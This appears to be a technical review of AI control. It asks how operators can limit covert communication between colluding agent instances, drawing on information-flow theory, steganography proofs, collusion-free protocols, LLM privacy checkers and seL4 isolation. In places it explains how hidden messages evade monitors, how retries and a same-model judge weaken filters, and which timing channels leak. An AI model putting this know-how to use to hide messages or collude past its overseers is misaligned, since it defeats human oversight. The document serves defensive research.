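Robustness is especially hard to achieve in reviews because A's verdict depends on a report that B wrote. If B can submit many drafts with different figures, it can infer what is in the file from which figures A accepts. Myers and colleagues consider full robustness too strict for many systems, so they relax it by allowing endorsement, an explicit statement that some untrusted data may count as trusted at a certain point. An operator might endorse one final draft and refuse resubmissions.

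This policy guards against an attacker who cannot read the secret and wants to trick the system into revealing it, but A can already read the file. If the operator suspects that A wants to help B, the consistent choice is to label everything A writes as untrusted. No release of A's verdicts is then robust until a check outside A endorses them.

### Intransitive noninterference: only through an intermediary

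The "where" question is about the route a message takes. Suppose A may send information to B only through a gate G. In the arrow notation for permitted flows, A → G and G → B hold but A → B does not, so the relation is intransitive, unlike Denning's.

Ordinary noninterference cannot express this policy. If A must not interfere with B, the purge function deletes all of A's actions, and B may not observe any effect of them even through G, but if A may interfere with B, nothing requires A to use G. Rushby illustrates the problem with a device that encrypts network traffic. The body of each message must go through the encryption unit, while the header, which the network must be able to read, goes through a bypass. The policy allows the incoming side to affect the outgoing side only through those two components.

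The solution, which Haigh and Young found and Rushby made precise, is to delete fewer actions. An action by A stays in the history if G acts later, since G might have passed its effects on. Consider this history:

1. A writes a first note.
2. G forwards what it has.
3. A writes a second note.

The ordinary purge for B deletes both notes. The new purge, which Rushby calls ipurge, keeps the first note and deletes the second, because G did nothing after it. The security condition is otherwise unchanged, so B may learn about the first note but not the second. With longer chains of intermediaries, ipurge keeps an action if later actions could have carried its effects to B along permitted arrows.

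The unwinding proof needs one change, which is to require step consistency only for pairs of states that look the same to both B and whoever is acting. When G forwards a note, what B sees next may therefore depend on what G could see. Rushby had a computer check the proof, which was sensible because Goguen and Meseguer's original treatment of such policies was incorrect.

He also derived a rule for systems that control access to storage correctly. If A can write to a location and B can read it, the policy must allow A → B. Here, A can write to G's inbox and G can write to B's inbox, but no location may be both writable by A and readable by B. An operator can check a list of file permissions against this rule mechanically, but the list must include every location the instances share.

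The theorem establishes that everything B learns about A comes through the gate G. Rushby notes that specifying what the intermediaries must do is "a separate problem". A gate that copies every note unread satisfies the definition, which is why Sabelfeld and Myers object that intransitive noninterference does not directly prevent laundering.

### What 200 verdicts can carry

Suppose A checks 200 items of B's work against the confidential file and answers "approve" or "reject" for each. The gate G is a short program that waits for all 200 answers, checks that each is one of the two permitted words, and sends them to B in the order of the original list.

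There are 2²⁰⁰ possible replies, so one reply can carry at most log₂ 2²⁰⁰ = 200 bits, or 25 bytes. Adding a third option, "unsure", gives 3²⁰⁰ possible replies and raises the limit to 200 × log₂ 3 ≈ 317 bits. A missing answer also counts as a third option if G passes the gap on to B. Fixing the order of the answers matters even more, because A's choice of order alone could otherwise carry log₂(200!) ≈ 1,245 bits, about six times as much as the answers themselves.

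G can lower the ceiling to roughly 54 bits by sending any reply with more than ten rejections to a person instead of to B, which leaves about 2⁵⁴ possible replies. This works well if most items are fine, but an honest reviewer of poor work will often exceed the limit.

Such a system can satisfy versions of all three policies. Everything passes through G, as intransitive noninterference requires. If the operator names the 200 answers as the approved expressions, delimited release holds. If the operator trusts A, chooses the items and accepts only one submission, B cannot steer the release. But none of these conditions fixes what "reject" means. The operator intends each answer to record whether an item agrees with the file, but A could use the answers to record 200 other yes-or-no facts about the file. The reply would have the same form, take the same route and stay under the same ceiling.

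Somebody has to compare the answers with the evidence to find out which facts they reflect. If ten of the 200 answers are false, a person who rechecks 20 items at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one. The check is much less useful for borderline items. If 30 items could reasonably go either way, A can choose 30 bits freely without giving an answer that anyone could call wrong. Delimited release could do better if a program could work out the right answer for every item, because the operator could name that calculation as the approved expression, but the operator would then hardly need A.

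### Who can approve a message in prose

A short program can check that an answer is one of two words, but not that a paragraph reveals only what the operator approved. Free text can also carry far more information than a choice between two words. A person could read every message, but that is too slow for operators who run thousands of instances.

One approach avoids free prose. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) has the application's developers define a finite set of candidate messages for each kind of exchange. In its scheduling example, one agent knows why a user is busy, and another needs only a meeting time. The candidates range from a full explanation to a single free slot. The system discards any candidate that breaks the rules or doesn't give the recipient enough to do its job, then sends the remaining one with the lowest estimated risk. If the developers use fixed forms, the agent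 can't choose its own wording.

Each message also carries conditions on its purpose, recipient and lifetime, and on whether anyone may forward, log or store it. Anything derived from the message inherits these conditions, which can be tightened but not loosened. Xu and colleagues compared this system with one that released the same text without enforceable conditions. Both protected the content equally well at release, but only the system with enforceable conditions blocked unauthorised forwarding, logging and storage, and retrieval after the message had expired.

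An extended version keeps a running total of estimated risk and blocks any message that would take the total over a limit, since messages that are harmless individually can be harmful together. If no candidate message is acceptable, the system can hand the private calculation to a trusted component, send nothing, or ask the user. The weak points are the risk estimate, which may itself come from a trained model, and the list of candidates. Xu and colleagues call a message "minimum-necessary" only relative to that list, and a developer can't list every useful thing a reviewer might need to say.

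*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a September 2026 system that protects the private records a personal assistant handles. FlowSeal allows free prose and uses a language model to judge it. Ordinary code sits between the agent and its tools and tracks protected records, including those the agent has read. When the agent tries to send or share something, this code checks the recipient. It lets the message through if the owner of the records has approved that recipient, and blocks it if the recipient is on a blacklist. For anyone else who lacks permission to see the relevant records, it makes a separate model call to judge the message.

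This call receives only the relevant protected records and the exact text the agent wants to send, not the conversation. It is instructed to block any text that reveals, confirms, denies, paraphrases or summarises a protected record, and it returns only SAFE or BLOCKED.

Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal against outsiders who tried to get private data from the agent, mostly by disguising their requests as ordinary work. Three new attacks of this kind extracted 43.8% to 75.6% of the sensitive items when the agent was protected only by an elaborate privacy prompt, and 0.5% to 2.3% with FlowSeal. Across all eight attacks in the study, FlowSeal leaked 0% to 3.3%. The agent with FlowSeal still completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% under the privacy prompt and 75.9% under the best of the other defences.

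The model call was essential. Replacing it with a rule that always answered SAFE raised leakage under one attack from 0.5% to 24.9%. With a rule that always answered BLOCKED, leakage was 1.3%, but the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. FlowSeal also withheld too much. In tests where the owner would consent if asked, it disclosed only 32.7% of the items it should have, while the other defences disclosed between 61.0% and 85.6%. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often.

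They prove that, under this design, no run of the agent can send an unapproved recipient anything derived from a protected record unless the model call wrongly returns SAFE. This is mostly a guarantee about where information can leave the system, similar to the one Rushby gives for a gate. What information leaves depends on the model's accuracy, which the proof takes as given.

### Why a judgement about meaning is not a proof about flow

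The model in FlowSeal judges whether a text is related in meaning to a record, whereas noninterference concerns whether the text would have changed if the record had. The two tests often give the same result, but a note confirming a meeting can be unrelated in meaning to a medical record and still depend on it, if the agent chose between two equally natural phrasings based on the record's contents. The checker can't detect this because it examines only one run. Shim and colleagues report that it also sometimes blocks harmless messages that mention a record without revealing its contents.

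An error rate also describes only the inputs that somebody tested, whereas a proof covers every input. FlowSeal's checker is known to miss some reworded facts, and it may also miss facts spread over several messages that each look harmless. An agent trying to leak information would look for such cases, and it might get many attempts, because FlowSeal lets an agent revise a blocked message and try again. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of wrongly passing a checker, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts would succeed is about 64%. A limit on retries therefore seems worth having even if it prevents some useful work.

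The designers have a reasonable case for accepting a fallible judge. The strict label rule would block nearly everything an agent writes after it reads a protected record, and little work got done in the test where the checker always answered BLOCKED. Simpler filters based on patterns or text similarity miss paraphrases and other indirect disclosures. The judge model has a narrow task with a one-word answer, and outsiders can't argue with it because it never sees the conversation. The agent can't skip the check either, since ordinary code decides when to call the judge. For a personal assistant whose likely alternative is a privacy prompt, this looks like a large improvement.

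But the case depends on Shim and colleagues' stated assumption that the agent is trustworthy and would not leak data on purpose. All their attackers are outsiders trying to mislead the agent. The leak rates are therefore weak evidence about an instance that tries to pass information to another copy of itself, because that instance has read the protected records and chooses the text that the checker sees. If the checker runs on the same model, the instance may also be good at predicting which text will pass.

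Other designers give the model less authority or better evidence. *GIF* (2026) describes a method for estimating which parts of an agent's input most influenced a proposed action. The method shows a model those parts, the user's task and the action, and asks it to allow or deny the action. This makes the decision closer to a judgement about information flow, though the paper states that the method does not replace formal policy semantics.

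*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer on which agents run, lets models that judge meaning veto a release or refer it for further review, but never authorise one. Each authorisation covers one release of an exact text to one recipient, based on particular versions of the source data, so an agent can't get a draft approved and then send an edited version. The design doesn't establish noninterference or control what a recipient does with a message after delivery. However, a model's mistaken approval isn't enough to release a message, because a fixed policy or a person must still permit it. This seems safer for copies that might be working together, but whoever gives permission has the same difficulty judging prose as the model.

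## Theory of hidden messages in permitted text

In 1983, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed a puzzle about two prisoners who want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and will punish them at the first sign of a secret message. Encrypting the letters would not help, because the warden would notice the gibberish, so the prisoners need letters that look ordinary and still carry the plan. This is steganography, which hides the existence of a message, whereas encryption hides only its content. Whoever checks the notes that A sends to B has the same job as the warden.

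Noninterference doesn't help the warden, because the rules allow the letters. But we can still use theory to work out when a warden could recognise a hidden message and how long that message could be.

### When a hidden message is undetectable

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a statistical test. Suppose that ordinary letters follow a probability distribution P_C, and letters with something hidden in them follow P_S. Cachin measured the difference by the relative entropy

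D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ (P_C(x) / P_S(x)),

where the sum runs over every possible letter x. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and positive otherwise. A hiding method is ε-secure if the relative entropy is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. Against a perfectly secure method, a warden who reads the letters does no better than one who guesses without reading them.

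The relative entropy ε also limits the warden's error rates. A warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε), which is about 93% for ε = 0.1. Over 100 such letters, if they are independent, the relative entropy adds up to 10, and the minimum miss rate falls to 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%. A monitor that keeps statistics over a long exchange can therefore do much better than one that judges each message separately, unless the hiding method is perfectly secure, in which case the relative entropy is zero for every letter and the total stays zero.

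This theory depends on knowing what ordinary letters look like. Cachin pointed out that encrypted letters would be perfectly secure if prisoners normally exchanged random bits, but no warden would allow that. With language models, the monitor seems unusually well placed, because anyone who has the weights can calculate how likely the model was to write a given reply. This helps if somebody has tampered with the program that runs the model, but much less if the model itself hides the message. In that case, the probabilities describe a model that already hides messages, and the operator may have no version that doesn't to compare it with.

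Perfect security has the same form as probabilistic noninterference, with the warden as the observer, because the probability of everything the warden sees stays the same whatever A hides. B can still read the message because B has something the warden lacks, usually a secret key. In Gray and Syverson's encryption box, for example, the output reveals nothing about A's bit to an ordinary observer, but anyone who also knows the random bit can recover A's bit. A monitor's statistics can therefore look normal while A sends information to B.

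### What cryptographers have proved possible

Cachin's definition allows the warden unlimited computing power. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, considered a warden who can only do feasible calculations, which is how cryptographers usually think about codebreakers. They proved that prisoners can hide messages from such a warden in almost any kind of communication, under these assumptions:

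- The prisoners share a secret key.
- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and modern encryption depends on them.
- Ordinary communication is unpredictable enough that, whatever came before, no possible next block has a probability of one half or more.
- The sender can draw perfect samples of ordinary communication at will, including several from the same point in a conversation.

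Hopper and colleagues also showed that secure steganography can exist only if one-way functions do. Either both exist or neither does, so a monitor that could detect every hidden message in unpredictable text would also undermine modern encryption. It is therefore very unlikely that anyone will build such a monitor.

In 2002, they considered the sampling assumption their weakest point, because a human can't write several independent versions of the same letter. The assumption suits language models rather well, since a program can return a model to the same point in a conversation and sample again. An agent that simply writes its reply doesn't have the control over sampling that this requires, but a compromised harness would.

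The proof also assumes that the warden only reads. A warden who replaces every letter with a fresh sample of ordinary communication will destroy anything hidden in it. Hopper and colleagues proved that hidden messages can survive if the warden can make only limited changes and the prisoners know roughly what the limits are. An operator faces no such limits, but replacing A's notes with random ordinary ones would also remove whatever A was supposed to tell B.

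Later results fit language models more closely. Schroeder de Witt describes a perfectly secure method from 2022 that works for any distribution of ordinary text, provided the parties share a random key and the receiver can at least partly model the sender's output. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) gives a mathematical criterion for identifying which perfectly secure methods carry the most information. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that two further methods, Meteor and Discop, are provably secure with language models. It also describes Vaikuntanathan and Zamir's 2026 result that two agents can hold a covert conversation that no feasible test can tell from an honest one, even if the auditor knows both agents' private contexts.

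According to Schroeder de Witt, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir's method lets agents establish a key within their conversation, if their ordinary text is mildly unpredictable, so they can use methods that need a shared key without starting with one. This matters most for separate copies of an agent, which start with no shared secret because the operator can inspect anything they share in their weights or instructions. The method does not protect against impersonation, so an operator could still test for it by posing as one of the agents.

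These theorems concern what is possible for parties that follow a suitable method, so experiments are needed to show what models actually do. In one experiment, reported in *Despite Instructions* (2026), several pairs of agents learned to pass on a confidential finding through permitted updates.

### What messages alone can tell a monitor

Pandey and colleagues studied a monitor that has the exact distribution of the messages, the frequency of each private fact, and a description of how an honest sender would write. It has no record of which private facts lay behind each message. They proved that this information is consistent with any amount of leakage from zero up to a maximum set by the distributions of facts and messages.

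In the simplest example, a sender reads an incident record and names one of 16 equally likely destinations for it, which takes four bits. Each message also contains a fifth bit. An honest sender chooses this bit at random, while a leaking sender uses it to reveal a private fact that is equally likely to be true or false. The honest sender's message therefore carries four bits of information about the record, and the leaking sender's carries five. The destinations, messages and resulting actions occur with the same frequencies in both cases, so no amount of data on them can distinguish the two senders.

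The difficulty that Ryan described for single runs also applies to probabilities, because even exact frequencies don't show what A would have written if the fact had been different.

Operators are often better placed than this monitor because they can record which files an instance had read when it wrote each message. In the example, an auditor who sees the private fact next to the message can identify the sender correctly 75% of the time from one message, and more often from several. An operator can also run A many times with one private fact changed and compare the replies. Both checks seem worth doing, but Pandey and colleagues show that they can fail if the sender and receiver share a fresh secret key bit for every message, because the text can then be statistically unrelated to the private fact for everyone except the receiver.

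### Two ceilings on what text can carry

Even when nobody can detect a hidden message, its length has a limit. Let M be the hidden message and S the text that B receives. B can't learn more about M than the entropy of the text, so

I(M; S) ≤ H(S),

where I(M; S), the mutual information, is the number of bits that S reveals about M on average. If the hidden message is perfectly undetectable, then S has the same distribution as ordinary text C, and H(S) = H(C). Therefore

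I(M; S) ≤ H(C).

We can call this the entropy ceiling. It limits how much hidden information can pass without any statistical trace. A secret key doesn't raise it, because knowing the key can only make the text more predictable to B. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that, for some simple sources of text, a sender can get as close to this ceiling as they like by using long enough blocks.

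The other limit comes from the format. If the channel accepts only K different messages, then

I(M; S) ≤ H(S) ≤ log₂ K.

This format ceiling applies even if A does not try to avoid detection. It is never lower than the entropy ceiling, because the entropy of a choice among K messages is highest when all are equally likely.

If A sends 200 verdicts of "approve" or "reject" about B's work, the format ceiling is 200 bits. If an honest reviewer rejects each item independently with a probability of 5%, each verdict has an entropy of about 0.29 bits, and the entropy ceiling for all 200 is about 57 bits. To send more, A would have to change the pattern of its rejections, which a monitor could in principle notice. A monitor that knows the right verdict for some items can predict the honest answers better, which lowers the entropy ceiling further. Improving the monitor's knowledge can therefore limit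 hidden messages in part as a stricter format would.

A strict format is not necessarily safer than prose if the agents use it often. Compare:

- 100 messages, each one of eight options: 100 × log₂ 8 = 300 bits.
- One reply of 300 tokens (words or parts of words), with one spare bit per token: 300 × 1 = 300 bits.

Either the short messages or the reply could carry a 256-bit encryption key. The format of the short messages limits A to 300 bits, whichever options it chooses. The 300-bit figure for the reply depends on a guess about how unpredictable ordinary prose is, and it limits only what A can send undetectably. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the reply's format allows up to 300 × log₂ 100,000, or about 4,980 bits.

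The operator can also lower the ceiling on the short messages by allowing fewer options or fewer messages. Cutting the options from eight to two lowers it to 100 bits, and cutting the messages from 100 to ten, with eight options still allowed, lowers it to 30 bits. Lowering the ceiling for prose is much harder, because an operator who could predict most of a reply would have little reason to ask for it.

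*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) explains what is needed to make a format ceiling hold in practice. The format must remove every choice that doesn't affect the meaning, including the order of fields, alternative names for the same tool, and the number of decimal places. A small program checks each message against one fixed form and rejects anything else before the other agent sees it. Tailor proves that the total leak is then at most what the fixed form can carry, plus stated allowances for timing, tool calls, wording and effects on the environment. The theorem assumes these allowances are correct, so somebody has to measure them, and a bad estimate makes the bound wrong. The strictest version of the check is also slow, with a median of 27.5 seconds per turn.

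Tailor also gives a lower limit. If the policy lets the sender choose freely among M different plans, that choice alone can carry log₂ M bits. With four acceptable plans at each of 50 turns, A can send 100 bits even if the format is perfect. A public rule for choosing among acceptable plans fixes this by taking the choice away from the agent. This works for plans that are equally good, but much of an agent's value lies in judging which plan is better.

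Pandey and colleagues get a much smaller upper bound when the task determines the right message. A trusted program extracts the incident's destination from the sender's text and passes on only that, in a fixed form. With 16 destinations and one code for rejected messages, the format can carry at most log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits. Most of this is information the receiver needs anyway. If the output differs from the correct destination in a fraction e of cases, and a private fact is equally likely to be true or false whatever that destination is, the message reveals at most 2e bits about the fact. In their test the error rate was 1.4%, which gives at most 0.028 bits.

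The bound holds even if the sender and receiver share a secret key. A sender can leak more only by sending more incidents to the wrong place, and an operator can look for such errors. But the bound covers only one message at a time, doesn't protect the destination itself, and doesn't extend to receivers that need free text.

### Taking away the sender's freedom

In *Collusion-Free Protocols*, Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005) showed that it may be possible to prevent hidden messages even when nobody can detect them. They studied games such as poker, played by exchanging messages without a trusted dealer. Cryptographers can replace the dealer with a protocol, a fixed sequence of steps that deals the cards and keeps them secret. But the secrecy depends on random choices, and two cheats can use those choices to tell each other what cards they hold.

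Lepinski and colleagues compared each protocol with an ideal game in which every player sits in a sealed room and can communicate only with an honest dealer. A protocol is collusion-free if cheats can coordinate no better under it than they could in that game. To achieve this, the players make all the protocol's random choices before anyone gets any cards, so there is nothing yet to reveal. During this stage they also exchange sealed physical envelopes, which give each player a secret that no accomplice can know. Once the game begins, a player still chooses when to bet or fold, but each choice has only one valid message. If a player sends anything else, the honest players stop the game.

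They proved that collusion-free protocols exist for every finite game in which everyone can see each move, given a standard cryptographic assumption. They also showed that none of these conditions can simply be dropped. For example, when a player exchanges cards in ordinary poker, everyone sees which ones, and a collusion-free protocol exists. If the other players learn only how many cards were exchanged, no such protocol exists.

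Some coordination remains possible even in the ideal game, because players can signal through their bets and cheating players can agree on a strategy before the game starts. Copies of one model may not need to communicate beforehand to do this. Lepinski and colleagues also excluded physical signals, such as coughing or the precise timing of a message, so an operator would still have to deal with timing channels separately.

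In 2008, Alwen, shelat and Visconti proposed using a trusted mediator instead of envelopes. Every message passes through the mediator, who adds fresh randomness to it. This removes any pattern the sender put into the message's random part, while the message keeps its function in the protocol. Their protocols covered two basic two-party tasks: committing to a value without revealing it, and proving a statement without revealing anything else.

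*Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model* (Alwen, Katz and colleagues, 2009) extended this to any calculation by any number of parties. The mediator sends each party a separately locked version of every message, so the parties never see one another's messages. At the end, each party learns only its own result.

In the 2008 design, a party could send information by choosing when to quit. In a protocol with r rounds, this allowed roughly log₂ r bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 rounds. The designers conjectured that this leak was unavoidable, but Alwen and colleagues disproved the conjecture with a protocol that reveals only whether anyone quit, which is one bit, and not who quit or when.

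The protection against collusion requires an honest mediator. A dishonest one could pass messages between cheating parties, although the protocol's usual guarantees of secrecy and correctness would still hold. Operators of AI agents can probably accept this condition, since they control the harness that already carries messages between instances.

These methods are harder to apply to prose. They work because a protocol specifies exactly which messages are equivalent, so a mediator can replace one encryption of a number with another encryption of the same number and the receiver loses nothing. Nobody has defined exactly when two paragraphs of English are equivalent. The mediator could ask another model to paraphrase A's note, which might remove information hidden in the wording. But the paraphrase has to keep the meaning, and A can hide information in the meaning too. Schroeder de Witt cites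 an argument to this effect by Motwani and colleagues, and a later finding that even simple paraphrasing made the agents significantly less useful.

If only one message were valid, A could contribute nothing. It seems more practical to let each instance reason in prose but require fixed forms for messages between instances. Pandey and colleagues use a simple mediator of this kind, a trusted program between sender and receiver. It works because their receiver needs only a destination, but it would be of little use if the receiver needed an explanation.

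### Why a small leak can do great harm

The ceilings are measured in bits, but an operator who lowers them presumably wants to reduce harm. Schroeder de Witt's strategic confinement argument is that limiting bits need not limit harm. It starts from a customer who can't calculate Lampson's bill and can check only that it looks roughly plausible, so they can only cap the leak. Within that cap, agents that reason about consequences can use even a single bit to leak the most damaging fact.

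Suppose an operator reduces a channel from 300 bits to 3. This prevents almost all of the leak if A wants to send a list of 10,000 addresses. But it achieves almost nothing if the worst thing A could reveal is whether one person has a certain diagnosis, because that takes only one bit.

According to Schroeder de Witt, a bound on bits still limits harm if the sender is not strategic, if the parties lack the shared knowledge to settle on the same damaging fact, or if the remaining capacity is below that fact's entropy. Showing that a capable agent is not strategic would be hard, since operators use such agents largely for their ability to plan. Relying on a lack of shared knowledge seems even less promising for copies of one model, though experiments are needed to measure how reliably they settle on the same choice.

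An operator can keep capacity low, but the condition as stated seems too weak. A fact that is equally likely to be true or false has an entropy of one bit. A capacity of 0.9 bits meets the condition, yet it could still let the receiver answer correctly about 98.7% of the time. Elsewhere in the same paper, Schroeder de Witt requires the channel to carry almost no information about the harmful fact, which is the safer standard. For rare facts, this requires a very small capacity. A diagnosis that applies to 1% of people has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, and the capacity would have to be well below that.

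Such low numbers are sometimes achievable. With the fixed form that Pandey and colleagues tested, a receiver guessing the private fact from one message would be right at most 51.4% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. This partly answers Schroeder de Witt's claim that capacity can't reach zero while the channel remains useful, because a channel can be useful for one purpose and carry almost nothing about an unrelated fact. But this doesn't help if the receiver needs the most damaging fact for its task.

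### Weighing leaks by their value

Some security researchers might object that they already knew this. Their field, quantitative information flow, measures how much a system leaks, and it can weigh a leak by its value to an attacker. The analyst chooses a gain function g(w, x), which gives the attacker's gain from taking action w when the secret is x. Before any message arrives, the attacker's best expected gain is

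V = max_w Σ p(x) g(w, x),

where the sum runs over the possible secrets x. The analyst then calculates the best expected gain after the attacker has seen a message, and divides it by V.

Suppose the attacker gains 1 for correctly guessing a diagnosis that is equally likely to be present or absent, and 0 for guessing wrong. A message that reveals the diagnosis raises the expected gain from ½ to 1, a ratio of 2, while a message that reveals one unrelated bit leaves it at ½, a ratio of 1. The weighted measure therefore differs between the two messages, even though each leaks one bit in the ordinary sense.

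Schroeder de Witt concedes that leakage and harm can diverge in this way, and that earlier work covers adaptive attackers and games between attackers and defenders. He replies that researchers who study confinement still judge systems by their channels and capacities, and that his argument is about what those guarantees imply. He adds that in quantitative information flow the analyst supplies the gain function, whereas strategic agents can choose the most damaging fact themselves, perhaps relying on shared knowledge that the overseer lacks.

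Who chooses the gain function matters less than it seems, because one bound covers every gain function that is never negative. If the attacker's best expected gain without seeing the message is V, a channel that accepts K different messages can raise it to at most K × V. Whatever action the attacker takes on receiving a particular message, the gain from the cases where that message arrives can't exceed what the same action would earn over all cases, which is at most V. Adding up over the K messages gives the bound.

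One yes-or-no answer can therefore at most double the attacker's expected gain, whatever the attacker values. This is reassuring when the secret is hard to guess. A thief who has one guess at a random four-digit PIN succeeds once in 10,000 tries, and a one-bit hint raises this to at most once in 5,000. But for the diagnosis, doubling the gain raises the attacker's chance of guessing correctly from 50% to 100%. The bound fails if a wrong action can leave the attacker worse off. An attacker who would otherwise do nothing has an expected gain of zero, and a single bit might make an attack worthwhile.

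A cap on bits limits harm in one sense, but it gives little protection for the yes-or-no facts that Schroeder de Witt worries about. His argument about those facts seems right, though the mathematics for describing them already existed.

He also expects the problem to get worse as agents become more capable. Although better monitors can find and narrow more channels, more capable agents can do more with the remaining capacity. If agents learn to authenticate their hidden messages, an operator can no longer expose the agents by posing as one of them.

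Schroeder de Witt therefore recommends limiting what the agents could achieve together, assuming that some hidden communication gets through. This means looking at what B can do as well as what A can send. If B can only draft a report for a person to review, a secret bit from A may change a sentence that the reviewer can correct. If B can make payments or publish documents, the same bit could determine whether B takes an action that nobody can undo.

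## Verified isolation and measured covert channels in computer systems

Definitions of noninterference describe abstract machines, so a proof is useful only if the real machine behaves like the abstract one. Researchers have come closest to showing this for seL4, a microkernel, which is a small operating system core that shares out memory and processor time and leaves almost everything else to ordinary programs. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C enforce a variant of intransitive noninterference. The Isabelle proof checker verified every step.

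### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4 can divide a machine into partitions. Each partition has its own programs, its own memory and its own part of the kernel's records, and a policy states which partitions may send information to which. One partition can hold a complete Linux system, which leaves enough room for an agent's harness, files and tools. An initial program sets up the partitions, hands out access rights and then destroys itself. The proof applies from that moment on.

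The kernel runs the partitions in a fixed order for fixed lengths of time. If instance A has nothing to do during its turn, the processor idles until the turn ends. If the kernel gave the spare time to instance B, B could infer that A had finished.

The theorem compares runs from two starting states that look the same to B and to every partition that may send B information, but differ in A's secrets. After the same number of steps, B's partition must have the same contents in both runs. Unlike the purge test, the theorem allows B to learn that A ran, but B could work that out from the fixed schedule anyway.

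The work took about 51 person-months and relied on an earlier proof that the C code does only what its specification allows, which had taken about 25 person-years. Nearly half of the 51 person-months went into removing every visible choice the specification had left open, because code could settle such a choice by copying a secret.

The proof also revealed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a partition could give up its own reference and find out whether another partition still held one. The fix is to keep a copy of every cross-partition reference where no partition can reach it, so that no partition ever holds the last one. Nobody had identified this channel beforehand, which is a good reason to use proofs that don't start from a list of known channels.

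The threat model is the most useful part of the result for AI. Murray and colleagues assume that all code in the partitions is malicious and colludes to break the policy, and that the attacker knows the kernel's code and configuration. These assumptions cover an agent that writes and runs its own attack software, so the operator doesn't need to know anything about the model, and the proof still holds when a more capable one comes out.

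However, the proof rests on these assumptions:

- The compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 450 lines of assembly code work correctly.
- The machine has a single processor, and no device reads or writes memory directly.
- The kernel's timer is the only source of interrupts, so programs have to keep checking their devices for new data.
- Partitions can't communicate through anything outside the machine.

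The seL4 Foundation reports that Proofcraft has since completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. But seL4's *Verified Configurations* still leave out the hardware that controls which memory a device can reach. This matters for AI because graphics processors and fast network cards normally access memory directly. An agent's sandbox doesn't need a graphics processor if the model runs elsewhere, but the server running the model does.

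### Why timing is harder

The 2013 proof covers what B can read but not how long B takes to read it, because its model of the machine measures time only in timer ticks.

Processors keep recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories. If A and B take turns on one processor, A's work pushes some of B's data out of the cache, and B then runs more slowly. B can learn something about A's work by timing its own. Branch predictors, which guess the instructions a program will need next, can leak in a similar way. Manufacturers leave these parts out of the interface they promise to programmers so that they can redesign them freely. A kernel developer therefore has no reliable description of them to reason about.

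Scheduling also leaks information. In the 2013 version of seL4, a partition could overrun its turn by calling the kernel just before the turn ended, which delayed the next partition. When A and B run at the same time on different cores (the separate processors on one chip), they compete for the connection to main memory, and each can detect the other's traffic.

An agent could use these channels even though language models are slow, because it can write a program that runs at the full speed of the machine.

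### Time protection, measured

Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, designed a set of defences and built them into an experimental version of seL4. The kernel does the following:

- It divides the large caches by choosing memory addresses so that A's data and B's data never compete for the same part.
- It empties, or flushes, the small caches and predictors inside a core whenever it switches from one partition to another.
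- It waits until a fixed time before starting the next partition, because a flush takes longer if A has changed more data.
- It gives each partition a separate copy of the kernel, because the kernel's own code leaves traces in the caches.

Ge and colleagues first divided only the memory that ordinary programs use, leaving the kernel shared. A sender could then signal to a receiver on the same core by choosing which kernel service to call. This channel carried 0.79 bits every 2 milliseconds, or 395 bits per second. With separate copies of the kernel, it carried only 0.0006 bits every 2 milliseconds.

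They then tested other shared parts of an x86 processor and an Arm processor. Random variation makes even a closed channel appear to leak a little, so they shuffled the data 100 times to break any link between sender and receiver and calculated how large an apparent leak chance could produce. A measurement above this noise threshold indicates a real leak. Some of the results, in thousandths of a bit per use, were:

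| Shared hardware | Unprotected | Protected | Noise threshold when protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| x86, first-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| x86, branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| x86, second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Arm, first-level data cache | 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| Arm, second-level cache | 1,900 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Arm, branch target buffer | 7.5 | 62.2 | 73.5 |

Most of the channels showed no detectable leak in the test, but the second-level cache on the x86 processor still leaked. Ge and colleagues attribute this to the prefetcher, a circuit that loads data before a program requests it. Turning it off reduced the leak to 6.4 thousandths of a bit, still above the noise threshold of 4.1 thousandths.

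With protection, the noise threshold for Arm's branch target buffer (part of the branch predictor) was about ten times the original leak, so the test could have missed a leak as large as the one it was supposed to rule out.

Protection caused little slowdown. Ge and colleagues ran scientific programs under full protection on a core shared with an attacking program, switching between the two every 10 milliseconds. The programs ran between 5.5% slower and 5.8% faster than without protection. Some ran faster because the attacker could no longer push their data out of the cache.

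But these results hold only if A and B never run at the same moment on the same chip. Ge and colleagues had no defence against signals sent through the connection to memory, so they assumed that all the active cores belong to one partition at any time. For public clouds, where this would waste too much hardware, they set the easier goal of stopping side channels, in which a program leaks by accident, but not deliberate leaks between two programs. This is sensible for clouds because customers are mostly strangers who have no reason to cooperate. An operator worried about collusion between copies of one agent can't make the same assumption, so a cloud provider's isolation between customers isn't evidence that the copies can't collude.

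Better hardware removes some of the gaps. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) added one instruction to a commercial processor whose design is public. The new instruction, combined with existing ones, lets the kernel clear everything inside a core at each switch. In tests of two caches and a branch predictor, the remaining leakage fell below the noise threshold. Programs ran 1.0% slower on average and at most 1.6% slower. The tests used a reprogrammable chip at a low clock speed, but the processor design is complex enough to suggest that the method isn't limited to simple processors.

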